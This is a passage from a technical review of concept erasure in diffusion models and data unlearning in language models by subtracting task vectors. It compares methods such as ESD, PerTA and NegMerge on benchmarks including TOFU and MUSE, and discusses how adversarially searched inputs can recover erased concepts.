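so the prediction for the empty prompt enters with a minus sign. If the edit shifted only that prediction away from Van Gogh, by an amount δ, the guided result would move towards him by (g − 1)δ. If it shifts both predictions by δ, the result moves away by δ. The success of the method on named concepts therefore shows that the change does carry over. An experiment with captioned fine-tuning would show how much the empty caption adds.

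### A test on every input of a small model

To claim that an edit works for any prompt, one needs a measure that doesn't depend on a chosen list of prompts. Pham and colleagues propose ranking inputs by their complexity L, for example the length of the prompt. Their measure, which they call unconditional safety, is

the smallest L for which some input of complexity L produces the concept with probability above ε

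where ε is now a small threshold, not a noise prediction. A higher value is better, since it means that only more complex inputs can bring the concept back. The measure refers to complexity because they suspect that, for some models, a long enough prompt might always succeed.

Nobody can check every prompt for Stable Diffusion, so the researchers built a small diffusion model that generates handwritten digits from a "prompt" of eight numbers. They allowed each number to take L equally spaced values and tested all L⁸ combinations. That is 390,625 inputs for L = 5 and 1,679,616 for L = 6, the largest grid for which they give a count.

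The concept to erase was the digit 0. One model learned, by ordinary fine-tuning, to draw one of the other nine digits when it received the prompt for 0. For the other, they fine-tuned the original model to draw only zeros, without using the prompt, and subtracted the weight change. On the normal prompts, the two edits look equally good. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the requested digit:

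| Model | Prompt for 0 | Prompts for other digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Fine-tuned to avoid 0 | 1.4% | 97.3% |
| Negation | 0.4% | 97.3% |

With five values per input number, the grid search found inputs that made the fine-tuned model draw a 0 with very high probability. Even the most effective input on each grid was much less likely to make the negated model draw a 0.

This is good evidence that a low score on the normal prompt does little to predict results on other inputs. It is weaker evidence that subtraction itself helps, because the two edits differ in both method and training inputs. The fine-tuned model learned to avoid 0 for only one prompt, while the negated model used a vector trained without prompts. Testing a model trained directly to avoid 0 under many inputs would show whether subtraction or the wider training makes the difference. Even the L = 6 grid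 leaves wide gaps between its points, so the test can't prove that no input produces a 0.

### Choosing the edit strength

Anyone editing Stable Diffusion this way has to choose the edit strength λ without being able to test every input. A weak edit may stop the model from responding to "Van Gogh" but still let other inputs produce the style. Pham and colleagues therefore use a method they call Diverse Inversion to assemble a varied set of test inputs.

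It finds 100 embeddings that make the original model produce the concept, spread evenly over five bands of similarity to the concept's name. Within each band, no two embeddings may be too similar. In a search for Van Gogh embeddings without these constraints, similarities to the name clustered around zero, so the test set would have covered only a small part of the range.

The editor then generates one picture for each of the 100 embeddings and one for the concept's name. CLIP rates how well each picture fits that name. The Erasure Score is the highest of these 101 ratings, so lower is better. Taking the maximum makes sense because a user needs only one input that produces the concept.

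The number of embeddings matters for the same reason. If 5% of all possible inputs still produce the concept after an edit, one random test input would reveal this 5% of the time, five would 23% of the time, and 100 would 99.4% of the time. These figures assume that the inputs are independent. Similar embeddings tend to succeed or fail together, so testing 100 near-copies would be little more informative than testing one.

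Pham and colleagues saw this effect when they raised λ until the Erasure Score for Van Gogh fell below 0.24. With fewer than five embeddings, a weak edit met this threshold, but a new search on the edited model still recovered the style. With more embeddings, a stronger edit was needed to meet the threshold, and it resisted the search better.

The control task measures the average CLIP similarity for six other concepts: art by Kilian Eng, art by Picasso, a garbage truck, a chain saw, Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. The editor plots this average against the Erasure Score for different values of λ and picks an acceptable compromise. This method sets no fixed limit on the damage to other concepts, unlike the rules that Ilharco and colleagues used for CLIP and GPT-2.

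Six concepts are a small sample of what Stable Diffusion can draw, and an average could hide the loss of one of them. CLIP similarity measures whether a picture fits its description, so a recognisable but ugly garbage truck could still score well. In the experiment with ten objects, two of them, the chain saw and the garbage truck, are also control concepts. If the control set stayed the same, successfully erasing either would have counted as damage.

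The embeddings come from the original model, whereas a determined user would search on the edited one. Pham and colleagues justify this by noting that inputs that work on one version of a model often work on another. The embeddings affect only the choice of settings, and the direction of the edit comes from the 30 pictures alone.

### Why leave out some layers?

Stronger edits suppress the concept for more inputs but also degrade other images more. Pham and colleagues improved this trade-off by leaving some blocks of the U-Net at their original weights. Earlier research on where networks store information had suggested that not every layer would need editing.

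The small-step formula shows how this can help. The effect of an edit on any output is a sum over the blocks:

∇f·τ = ∇₁f·τ₁ + ∇₂f·τ₂ + …

Here τ₁ is the part of the task vector that belongs to block 1, and ∇₁f is the matching part of the gradient. Suppose that, at λ = 1, two blocks contribute as follows:

| Edited part | Reduction in target | Damage to control |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
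| Block 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Block 2 causes most of the damage and contributes little to the erasure. If the editor leaves it out and raises λ to 1.17, the target still falls by 0.7, but the damage is only about 0.12.

Which blocks to leave out depends on the concept. Pham and colleagues show an edit to all the blocks for Van Gogh and to only some of them for the French horn. An editor has to find the right selection by trial, again using the Erasure Score and the control task. Each extra choice makes it easier to overfit the settings to those test inputs.

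### How robust is the result?

For the ten objects, Pham and colleagues generated 500 images from each object's name and 500 from an input that they had searched for after the edit. These are the average shares of images in which a classifier recognised the object:

| Method | Object's name | Searched input |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.9% | – |
| Negation | 10.8% | 0.2% |
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% |
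| Unified Concept Editing | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23.0% | 79.5% |

Unified Concept Editing calculates new cross-attention weights directly, without training. The last two methods steer the generation and leave the weights alone.

ESD almost completely blocks plain requests, but after negation the model still drew a recognisable French horn in 26% of images and a parachute in 19%. With inputs found by search, negation works better than ESD, and the object still appears in 60% of images after ESD.

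The 0.2% figure makes negation look more effective than it is. A good search should do at least as well as the object's ordinary name, which worked 10.8% of the time. For "parachute", the name succeeded in 19.2% of images and the searched input in none. The search evidently missed inputs known to work, so it can't show that none exist. The table supports only the conclusion that the kind of search that easily defeats ESD does not defeat negation.

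*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on ten objects and three art styles, again using Stable Diffusion 1.4. The team included researchers who had worked on ESD and others who had worked on negation. Their search found inputs that produced the erased concept more often than its name did. After negation, the classifier recognised the concept in 2.2% of images generated from its name and 6.2% of those generated from searched inputs. The figures were 1.0% and 31.8% for ESD-u, and 3.6% and 65.9% for ESD-x. This fits the idea that the more closely an edit depends on the prompt, the easier it is to get around. However, a negated model can still complete a picture of the concept when given part of one.

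Lu and colleagues also tested how well each edited model could still generate unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised the right concept in 60.4% of images after negation, compared with 70.4% after ESD-u and 71.3% after ESD-x. Gradient ascent, which had ruined CLIP and GPT-2, left a usable model here. Only 0.6% of searched inputs still produced the erased concept, but accuracy on unrelated concepts fell to 52.2%. The more robust methods in this comparison generally did more damage, so negation may beat ESD partly because it is a stronger edit. A fairer test would set every method to cause the same damage and then compare how much of the concept remains.

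Pham and colleagues call the damage from strong edits a notable drawback. They also leave open how to erase many concepts without badly degrading others. If each erasure left 98% of the model's accuracy on other concepts, and the losses multiplied, 50 erasures would leave 36%. The vectors for related concepts, such as several Impressionist painters, would probably overlap and do more harm to the features those concepts share. Pham and colleagues also did not test how broad or narrow a concept can be, so it is unclear whether one vector could erase all weapons, for instance, or a single character without affecting others from the same film.

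### Updates that learn to erase

Most later methods have followed ESD rather than negation. They train a weight change directly to suppress the concept and then add it to the model. Many store this learned erasure update as a LoRA, which makes it look just like a task vector in a file. But the two edits have opposite signs:

negation: θ_pre − λτ, where τ comes from training to produce the concept

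learned erasure: θ_pre + Δ, where Δ comes from training to suppress it

Mixing up the two could strengthen the concept instead of erasing it. The more important difference is that a learned update comes from training the model that people will use. The loss can penalize changes to other pictures, and training can correct for curvature along the way. Negation can't make these corrections because no training follows the subtraction. But a learned update reliably covers only the inputs used in training, which usually contain the concept's name.

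*UnGuide* shows how close such updates are to ESD. To make Stable Diffusion forget cats, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *UnGuide*, train a LoRA on the cross-attention layers with the target

ε(x, m) − γ[ε(x, c) − ε(x, m)]

where c is the prompt for the cat, m is a neutral or replacement prompt, and γ sets the strength. If m is the empty prompt, this is ESD's target exactly.

They found that such a LoRA erases a concept effectively but can also distort unrelated pictures, for example of dogs. Their solution is to run the original and the edited model side by side and combine their guided predictions:

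w × (original) + (1 − w) × (edited)

With w = 1, the result is the original model's prediction. With w = −1, the result is twice the edited model's prediction minus the original model's, which extrapolates past the edited model much as negation extrapolates past the pre-trained weights. The program chooses w for each prompt by comparing the two models' predictions on partly denoised images. If the edited model's outputs vary a lot, the prompt probably concerns the erased concept, and the program sets w to −1 or less; otherwise, it sets w to at least 1.

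This protects unrelated pictures, but the program needs predictions from two models. It also needs the original weights, so anyone who has the files can run the original model. The method therefore suits a company that runs the generator on its own servers better than one that publishes the weights.

Carter (2025), in *TRACE*, combines a direct calculation with training. Let e_w be the embedding of the unwanted word and e_u that of a neutral one. In each cross-attention layer, the method changes the matrices W that read the prompt by

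ΔW = (We_u − We_w)e_wᵀ / ‖e_w‖²

so that the unwanted word has the same effect as the neutral one. This is the formula for ROME with C set to the identity matrix, which means that it makes no allowance for other words with overlapping embeddings. Carter then trains a small LoRA to complete the erasure and repair some of the damage. The training target departs from the original only in the later denoising steps, after the layout of the picture has formed.

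Carter reports that the method produced nudity for 2% of a set of explicit prompts, compared with 15% for ESD and 50% for the original model. These figures need independent confirmation. The paper is a single-author preprint with unresolved references to its own equations, and it describes its test set, I2P, as having 400 prompts, whereas Gandikota and colleagues used 4,703 from the benchmark of that name. Its proof of perfect erasure covers only prompts that contain the unwanted word, and it ignores the information about that word that the text encoder spreads to the embeddings of neighbouring words.

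### Several concepts at once

Learned updates and directly calculated edits have had more success than negation at erasing large numbers of concepts. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) reports results on 50 celebrities for SPEED, a method that calculates its edit directly. The erased people remained recognisable in 3.5% of images, and accuracy for the people to be kept was 88.5%. That accuracy fell to 79.3% when Lee and colleagues combined the edit with a text encoder trained to suppress nudity. Evidently, even edits to different parts of a model can interfere with each other. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) addresses such interference when a developer erases concepts one after another.

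Erasing two concepts that appear in the same picture is harder still. *MOSAIC* (Ko, Kim and Lee, 2026) studies this with FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator that can draw Mario and a polar bear in one scene. It trains a separate erasure LoRA for each concept, using a target of the same form as ESD's plus terms that protect other concepts. During generation, it compares each edited model with the original, region by region. It uses the Mario-erased model's prediction in the region where the Mario LoRA makes the largest difference, does the same for the polar bear, and uses the original model's prediction elsewhere. Each LoRA takes 200 training steps, so only the blending is training-free, although Ko and colleagues apply that term to the whole framework.

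They compared this with two other methods, one of which, MACE, merges all the LoRAs into a single set of weights. The table shows the erasure success rate when a prompt asked for two unwanted concepts:

| Method | Two characters | A character and an object |
|---|---|---|
| EraseAnything | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| MACE | 29.2% | 20.9% |
| Mosaic | 55.2% | 34.2% |

Even the best method failed in almost half the cases with two characters and in two thirds of those with a character and an object. It also needed about 2.5 times as much computation per picture as the original model. Keeping the updates separate worked better here than merging them into the weights, which is discouraging for subtracting a sum of task vectors. But Ko and colleagues had to adapt MACE to a type of model it was not designed for, and they did not test negation.

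### Newer image generators

There seems to be no published test of plain negation on a newer image generator such as FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. Lee and colleagues describe Pham and colleagues' method but leave it out of their comparison on FLUX. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* uses parts of task vectors to mix styles in diffusion models rather than erase them.

The newer models use a transformer without separate cross-attention layers, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a U-Net. They also learn by flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (the direction in which to move the noisy image) instead of the noise. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) argues that earlier erasure methods therefore don't apply directly to such models. Its method removes the concept's direction from the velocity during generation and leaves the weights unchanged.

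Researchers have nevertheless adapted some of the older methods. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of ESD's loss that uses velocities instead of noise predictions. Lee and colleagues found that an adapted ESD reduced the share of FLUX images with nudity from 88% to 41% on one set of adversarial prompts.

Negation should need less adaptation than ESD because it requires only fine-tuning the model on pictures of the concept and subtracting the weight change, and doesn't depend on cross-attention or noise. The results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't settle whether the weights of these models are disentangled enough to make this edit without degrading other pictures.

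## Can subtraction make a language model forget particular training data?

Subtracting a task vector can stop a language model from reproducing particular training data, but it tends to make the model forget a lot of similar data too. Weakening the edit, either uniformly or weight by weight, considerably reduces this damage but does not eliminate it.

### What counts as forgetting?

People ask for data to be removed for legal and ethical reasons. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that their personal data be erased, and newspapers and authors have sued over copyrighted text in training sets. A developer could comply exactly by deleting the data and retraining the model from scratch, but this costs too much to repeat for every request. Machine unlearning is the attempt to get the same result cheaply. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025)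 defines its goal as a model whose outputs are as close as possible to those of a model retrained without the forget set, the data whose influence is to be removed.

As with social bias, an edit can overcorrect. A model that never saw a news article can still guess some of the facts in it, so always avoiding the right answers can reveal that the article was in the training data.

Retraining a large model just for comparison is too expensive even for research, so researchers fine-tune an existing model on new data and then try to remove part of that data. As a reference, they fine-tune a second copy of the existing model only on the retain set, the data that should stay. All the results below concern data learned by fine-tuning, which may be easier to remove than data learned in pre-training.

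### TOFU: forgetting invented authors

For *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Since the authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from fine-tuning. The task is to make a model trained on all 200 forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

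The measure of forgetting starts from the truth ratio. For each question, this is

(average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a paraphrased right answer)

with every probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A model that gives the wrong answers 0.1 on average and the right one 0.4 has a ratio of 0.25, so it evidently knows something. A model that cannot tell them apart has a ratio near 1.

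Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the edited model's ratios with the reference model's over all questions in the forget set. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 30% of one model's ratios and 45% of the other's are below 0.5, the gap at that point is 0.15. A p-value above 0.05 means that the test can't reliably distinguish the models, which is the goal of the edit.

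Forget quality is hard to compare between tasks because the test uses more questions when the forget set is larger. The same gap of 0.1 gives a p-value of about 0.99 with the 40 questions of the 1% task, 0.27 with 200 questions and 0.04 with 400. An edit can therefore seem to get worse on the larger tasks even though its difference from the reference model has stayed the same.

Model utility measures the damage. It is the harmonic mean of nine scores between 0 and 1, which come from applying three measures of answer quality to the retained authors, to real authors and to general facts about the world. A single low score lowers a harmonic mean sharply. If eight scores are 0.6 and one is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.53 but the harmonic mean is 0.08.

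Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent and three other training methods. On the 1% task, none of them reached a p-value of 0.05. On the larger tasks, the models with good forget quality had become unusable. In one case, accuracy fell most for the retained authors, whose data was most like the forget set. It fell less for real authors and hardly at all for world facts.

### MUSE: forgetting news and novels

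Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used real text instead: BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Their benchmark has six criteria, of which four apply to a single edit:

- The model should not continue passages from the forget set word for word.
- It should not be able to answer questions about them.
- It should still be able to answer questions about the retain set.
- An attacker should not be able to work out that the forget set was in the training data.

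The other two criteria concern larger forget sets and repeated requests. The scores for word-for-word copying and for answers measure overlap with the true text, from 0 to 100.

For the last of the four, the attacker tries to distinguish forget-set articles from articles the model never saw, based on how well the model predicts each text. The privacy score is the percentage difference between the attacker's result on the edited model and on the reference model. Zero is ideal. A large negative score means the model still predicts the forgotten articles suspiciously well, and a large positive score means it predicts them suspiciously badly.

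### Two ways to build the vector

Call the original model θ₀ and the model trained on all the data θ_full. An editor can make a forgetting vector by fine-tuning either of them on the forget set. With θ_f for the model that results, the two edits are

from the original model: θ_full − λ(θ_f − θ₀)

from the model that holds the data: θ_full − λ(θ_f − θ_full)

There is a good argument for starting from the original model. As Zhou and colleagues proved for small training steps, the changes from separate datasets nearly add up, so

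θ_full ≈ θ₀ + τ_f + τ_r

where τ_f comes from the forget set and τ_r from the retain set. Subtracting τ_f at full strength then leaves approximately θ₀ + τ_r, which is the reference model.

In longer training, however, what a model learns from one example affects what it learns from the next. The examples for all 200 TOFU authors share an answer format, and once the model has learned it from some of them, the others add little. But a model trained on only two authors has to learn the format from those two. Suppose one weight controls the format, and it rises from 0 to 1.0 in training on all the data and to 0.8 in training on the forget set alone. Subtraction leaves the weight at 0.2, but in the reference model it would be close to 1.0, because that model would learn the format from the retain set.

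A vector that starts from θ_full should contain less of this shared skill, as with Alpaca-LoRA. But θ_full has also already learned the forget set, and on CLIP, negation worked worst where the model had little left to learn from fine-tuning. Often the editor has to start from θ_full anyway, because no useful earlier model exists if the unwanted data was part of pre-training. This was the case in the GPT-2 toxicity experiment.

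### How did task vectors do in MUSE?

Lee and colleagues built their vector from the model that held the data and compared it with seven other methods. Most of the others were versions of gradient ascent or of negative preference optimisation (NPO), which is a gentler form of it. Gradient ascent always pushes down the log-probability of the forget-set text with the same weight. NPO minimises the loss

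(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where r is the text's current probability divided by its probability before the edit. Differentiating this with respect to log r gives the weight of the push:

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r = 1 and the weight is 1, as in gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the value used in MUSE, the weight falls to 0.18 once the text has become ten billion times less probable. Because the weight shrinks as the model forgets, the model collapses more slowly, but it also forgets less. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared the two methods and found that gradient ascent removed the targeted data more strongly.

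These are some of the results for the news articles, on a model with 7 billion weights:

| Model | Copying, forget set | Answers, forget set | Answers, retain set | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.4 |
| NPO, kept close to the old model on retained data | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | −95.8 |
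| Negation | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | −99.8 |

Negation had almost no effect, and little more on the Harry Potter books, where the score for copying fell from 99.8 to 99.7 and the score for answers from 59.4 to 52.4. The reference model scored 14.3 and 28.9. Lee and colleagues' own results contradict their introduction, which describes task vectors as especially effective at removing memorised text.

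The edit strength is also puzzling. An appendix lists it as 2⁹, or 512, but the formula in the main text has no multiplier. Moving a model's weights 512 times as far as ten epochs of fine-tuning did should ruin the model. Either the vector was extremely short or the number means something else, so this result is weak evidence against negation in general.

A good privacy score can be misleading. In the table, gradient ascent has the best score of all the methods on the news articles, but the resulting model can no longer answer anything. Presumably it predicts every text so badly that the attacker has nothing to compare.

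In *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result from negation on the same articles. They built the vector from the original model and used a learning rate ten times higher. Their edited model scored 1.1 on answers about the forget set, but only 2.3 on answers about the retain set, and it responded to one question with a string of ones and full stops. Because both the starting model and the learning rate differed, the two experiments can't show which matters more.

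### Per-parameter Task Arithmetic

Cai and colleagues call this kind of damage over-forgetting. They examined the 30 weights that subtraction changed most on the 1% TOFU task and found that most moved in the direction that raises the loss on the retain set. The relation between a weight's change and the retain loss varied from weight to weight, which they take as a reason not to use the same λ for every weight.

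Their method, PerTA, multiplies each entry of the task vector by its own factor w before subtracting it. To calculate the factors, the editor computes the gradient of the loss once on the forget set (g_f) and once on the retain set (g_r), both at the original model. For each weight,

w = |g_f| / (|g_f| + |g_r|)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This version is PerTA-grad. The other version, PerTA-fisher, squares the gradients:

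w = g_f² / (g_f² + g_r²)

Squaring pushes the factors towards 0 and 1:

| Forget-set gradient | Retain-set gradient | w, PerTA-grad | w, PerTA-fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

In the first row, the weight matters mostly for the forget set, so PerTA applies nearly the whole subtraction. In the last row, PerTA applies almost none.

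The name PerTA-fisher is a little misleading. Fisher information, which Elastic Weight Removal uses, is the average of the squared gradients of individual examples, whereas PerTA squares the average gradient. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1, the Fisher value is 1 but the squared average is 0. A weight that matters a lot to individual examples can therefore look unimportant.

The absolute values also discard the sign, which was the basis of the diagnosis. Lowering a weight raises the retain-set loss where g_r is negative and reduces it where g_r is positive. PerTA holds back the edit equally in both cases, although it does harm only in the first. (Sign-consensus merging makes a different use of signs, keeping the changes on which several vectors agree.)

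### Results on TOFU

Cai and colleagues report the logarithm of forget quality, so 0 is perfect and −1.3 corresponds to the usual threshold of 0.05. They don't give the base, but their values fit base-10 logarithms of the p-values possible with 40 questions. They also report extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word once it has the beginning. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to produce the other 15, the extraction strength is 0.75. Extraction strength should be low for the forget set and high for the retain set.

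The table gives averages over the three tasks for a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights. The half-strength row is the average of the separate results that Cai and colleagues list for λ = 0.5.

| Model | Log forget quality | Utility | Extraction, forget set | Extraction, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | −11.81 | 0.599 | 0.726 | 0.737 |
| Reference | 0 | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.748 |
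| Gradient ascent | −81.11 | 0.199 | 0.086 | 0.244 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | −8.72 | 0.491 | 0.112 | 0.295 |
| NPO | −4.84 | 0.198 | 0.086 | 0.246 |
| NPO with retain-set training | −3.53 | 0.493 | 0.122 | 0.316 |
| Negation, full strength | −6.17 | 0.495 | 0.059 | 0.207 |
| Negation, half strength | −1.82 | 0.565 | 0.096 | 0.439 |
| PerTA-grad | −0.69 | 0.556 | 0.072 | 0.376 |
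| PerTA-fisher | −0.87 | 0.562 | 0.080 | 0.414 |

Full-strength negation makes the model forget both the chosen authors and the others. Extraction strength on the retain set falls from 0.737 to 0.207. Forget quality is good for the 1% task (−0.39) but poor for the 5% (−5.62) and 10% (−12.51) tasks. PerTA-grad stays above the threshold of −1.3 on all three.

PerTA still loses a lot of knowledge the model should keep. With PerTA-grad, extraction strength on the retain set is half that of the reference model, and on the 10% task about a third (0.266 against 0.746). Utility is only slightly lower, at 0.556 against 0.596, because six of its nine scores concern real authors and world facts, which the model learned before fine-tuning. However, a model can score badly on extraction strength even when it gives the right answer in slightly different words.

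Much of the improvement comes from weakening the edit. Halving λ achieves about four fifths of PerTA-grad's gain in forget quality over full-strength negation, and it preserves more of the retain set than either version of PerTA. The individual factors mainly help the model forget more thoroughly at a similar level of damage. This makes sense if the two gradients are often alike, since w is 0.5 wherever they match, and the forgotten and retained authors are the same sort of data. Cai and colleagues note that uniform scaling is very sensitive to the choice of λ. The best value would be hard to find without a reference model, and PerTA avoids that search.

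### Is subtraction better than training the model to forget?

PerTA clearly beats gradient ascent and NPO on these averages, but the results differ widely between tasks. On the 1% task, gradient ascent and NPO kept utility at about 0.6. They also kept extraction strength on the retain set at about 0.65, better than PerTA-grad's 0.55. But they forgot less, with an extraction strength of about 0.18 on the forget set against PerTA-grad's 0.075. On the 10% task, gradient ascent and NPO both reduced utility to zero.

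The training schedule may account for part of this collapse. Cai and colleagues trained for ten epochs on every task, so ten times as much data to forget meant ten times as many steps. A developer who saw a model collapsing would stop sooner. But for the task vectors on TOFU, they extended training to 20 epochs so that the model would fully learn the forget set. They ran all of these comparisons themselves, including those with rival methods. A fairer test would tune the length of training for each method and task.

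PerTA is also faster, but not always by much. On the 10% task it took 6.9 minutes, compared with 7.3 for gradient ascent and 23 for NPO, both with retain-set training. Nearly all of PerTA's time goes on fine-tuning and computing gradients, and the subtraction takes a fraction of a second. Using only a fifth of the data for the gradients gave similar results and cut the total to 5.3 minutes.

The results on other models are weaker. On the 5% task, PerTA-grad's log forget quality was −4.53 for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and −3.55 for Phi-3.5, so the test easily distinguished both from their reference models. The larger Llama kept most of the retain set (0.882 against 0.992) but also more than twice as much of the forget set as its reference (0.164 against 0.074). On both models, PerTA still had better forget quality than the four training methods, but Cai and colleagues don't report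 results for plain negation on either model.

On the MUSE news articles, PerTA-grad came much closer to the reference model than full-strength negation did. It scored 38.8 on answers about the forget set, compared with 32.8 for the reference, and 41.6 on the retain set, compared with 56.0. When asked about a tour guide in one of the forgotten articles, the edited model invented a name. Cai and colleagues count this as a success, since a model that never read the article might do the same. But someone who has asked a company to delete their data may be no better off if the model replaces it with a false statement. Cai and colleagues suggest adding a second task vector, trained on answers such as "I don't know", but did not test this.

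### Does it matter how the model learned the data?

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, kept the facts the same and varied the training text that contained them. They tested gradient ascent and plain task vectors on an extended version of TOFU and a second dataset of 862 facts about 100 invented people. They built the vectors from the model that had been trained on the data. They tried a range of λ values rather than one, and plotted how much other knowledge the model retained against how much it retained of the forget set. This avoids much of the difficulty of comparing edits of different strengths.

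Forgetting worked better when the model had learned each fact from several paraphrases instead of one sentence. The edit then removed more of the original wording and left the model less able to produce the fact in response to new phrasings. Fine-tuning on one version of each TOFU answer seems to teach a model the wording more than the fact. After such training, a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 gave an average probability of 0.99 to the answers it had seen and 0.12 to paraphrased question-and-answer pairs. Some of that gap is inevitable because an answer can be phrased in many ways, but a benchmark like this may partly measure whether a model has forgotten specific wording.

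Forgetting was much harder when a single passage contained both facts to forget and facts to keep. TOFU avoids this problem by removing whole authors. A real request might concern only the home address in a biography, and subtracting a vector trained on the whole passage would also weaken the model's recall of the rest. Wu and colleagues suggest that, before training, developers separate facts they may later have to remove from the rest of the text. This is possible for a company's own customer records but hardly for text collected from the web.

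## How can the edit be made to spare what should be kept?

Subtracting a vector trained on toxic comments also weakens whatever else the model learned from them, such as their grammar, topics and format. *Ethos* (Gao, Niu and colleagues, 2024) reports that subtracting such a vector from OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, reduced toxic outputs from 15.5% to 1.0% but raised perplexity from 12.5 to 16.6.

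Two training runs on the same comments with slightly different settings end at different weights, so the vector also contains random effects of training. The simplest way to limit the damage from subtracting these effects, or the useful things the model learned, is to subtract less of the vector. Other methods first change the vector by averaging out the random effects or removing what was useful.

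### Choosing the edit strength

Ilharco and colleagues used the largest λ that kept the damage to the control task within a fixed limit. Because a network's outputs don't change linearly with its weights, a larger λ can sometimes suppress the behaviour less, so it is safer to pick the value within that limit that gives the lowest score for the unwanted behaviour. The editor should measure both the behaviour and the control task on data not used in fine-tuning.

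The lowest score among several edited models is too optimistic to report as the final result. Suppose an editor makes 30 edited models that all have a true accuracy of 20% on the pictures they should forget, and measures each model on its own sample of 1,000 pictures. The lowest of the 30 scores would typically be about 17.4%. (The bias is smaller if all the models see the same pictures.) A fair estimate needs data that the editor has used for neither training nor selection.

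Weakening the edit by lowering λ helps most when the damage grows faster than the benefit. This happened with OPT-1.3B, where the negated model's perplexity rose sharply once λ went above 0.5. But changing λ can't change the proportions of useful and unwanted learned behavior in the vector.

### Why do training settings matter?

With plain gradient descent, the task vector is the sum of all the training steps:

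τ = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

Here η is the learning rate, T is the number of steps and g₁ to g_T are the gradients at each step. If the gradient never changed, doubling η or T would double the vector, and halving λ would cancel the difference. In practice the gradient changes as the model learns, so changing η or T also changes the vector's direction. Suppose a short run gives τ = (0.30, 0.10). A run that gives (0.60, 0.20) produces the same edits at half the λ. But if a run gives (0.50, 0.40), its vector has a different direction, and no λ can make the two match.

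Longer training may teach a model more about individual examples, such as rare names, after it has learned what the examples have in common. A higher learning rate can move the weights to a region where interpolating between the two models no longer works well, as in the model-soup experiments.

Kim, Han and Choe (2025), in *NegMerge*, measured how sensitive negation is to fine-tuning settings. They fine-tuned many copies of CLIP on each of eight image datasets and subtracted each copy's task vector separately. Accuracy on the dataset the model was supposed to forget varied by up to 15 percentage points across settings. The vectors that reduced ImageNet accuracy the least also tended to produce the least forgetting.

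In the main experiments, the 30 copies for each dataset were trained with the same learning rate and number of epochs. They differed only in augmentation, the random alterations that the training program makes to each picture. The program made one to three alterations, at ten levels of strength. Even a choice that seems minor can therefore change the result considerably.

The separate effects of learning rate and training length are less clear. In another experiment, Kim, Han and Choe varied the learning rate twentyfold, but they also changed two other settings and reported only the best single vector and the merged one. An editor who gets a poor result can't easily tell which setting caused it.

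### Keeping the entries on which several models agree

Normally, an editor who tries 30 settings keeps the best vector and discards the other 29. NegMerge combines them all. It averages the vectors, but keeps an entry only if it has the same sign in every one of them:

τ_merged = m ⊙ (τ₁ + … + τₙ)/n

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and m is a list with a 1 wherever all n signs agree and a 0 everywhere else. With three vectors of three entries, the calculation looks like this:

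| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ₁ | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| τ₂ | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| τ₃ | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.03 | −0.20 |
| τ_merged | 0.30 | 0 | −0.20 |

The signs of the second entry conflict, so the second weight does not change. If the pre-trained weights are (0.50, −0.20, 0.10), subtracting the merged vector at λ = 0.5 gives (0.35, −0.20, 0.20).

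The rationale is that every run learned the same data, so changes that the data required should have the same sign across runs, while changes that depended on the settings should vary. If signs were random, all 30 vectors would agree on a given entry about once in 540 million times. In the experiments, they agreed on 5 to 10% of all the model's weights. Fine-tuning had left about half of the weights unchanged, mostly because the attention layers were frozen, so the rule keeps between 10 and 20% of the changes that training made.

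The table shows average accuracy on the eight datasets after the edit, where lower is better. The researchers chose λ so that each model kept about 95% of its ImageNet accuracy.

| Edit | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 55.5% | 65.2% |
| Best single vector | 23.6% | 20.6% | 19.2% |
| Average of all vectors | 22.5% | 21.5% | 18.1% |
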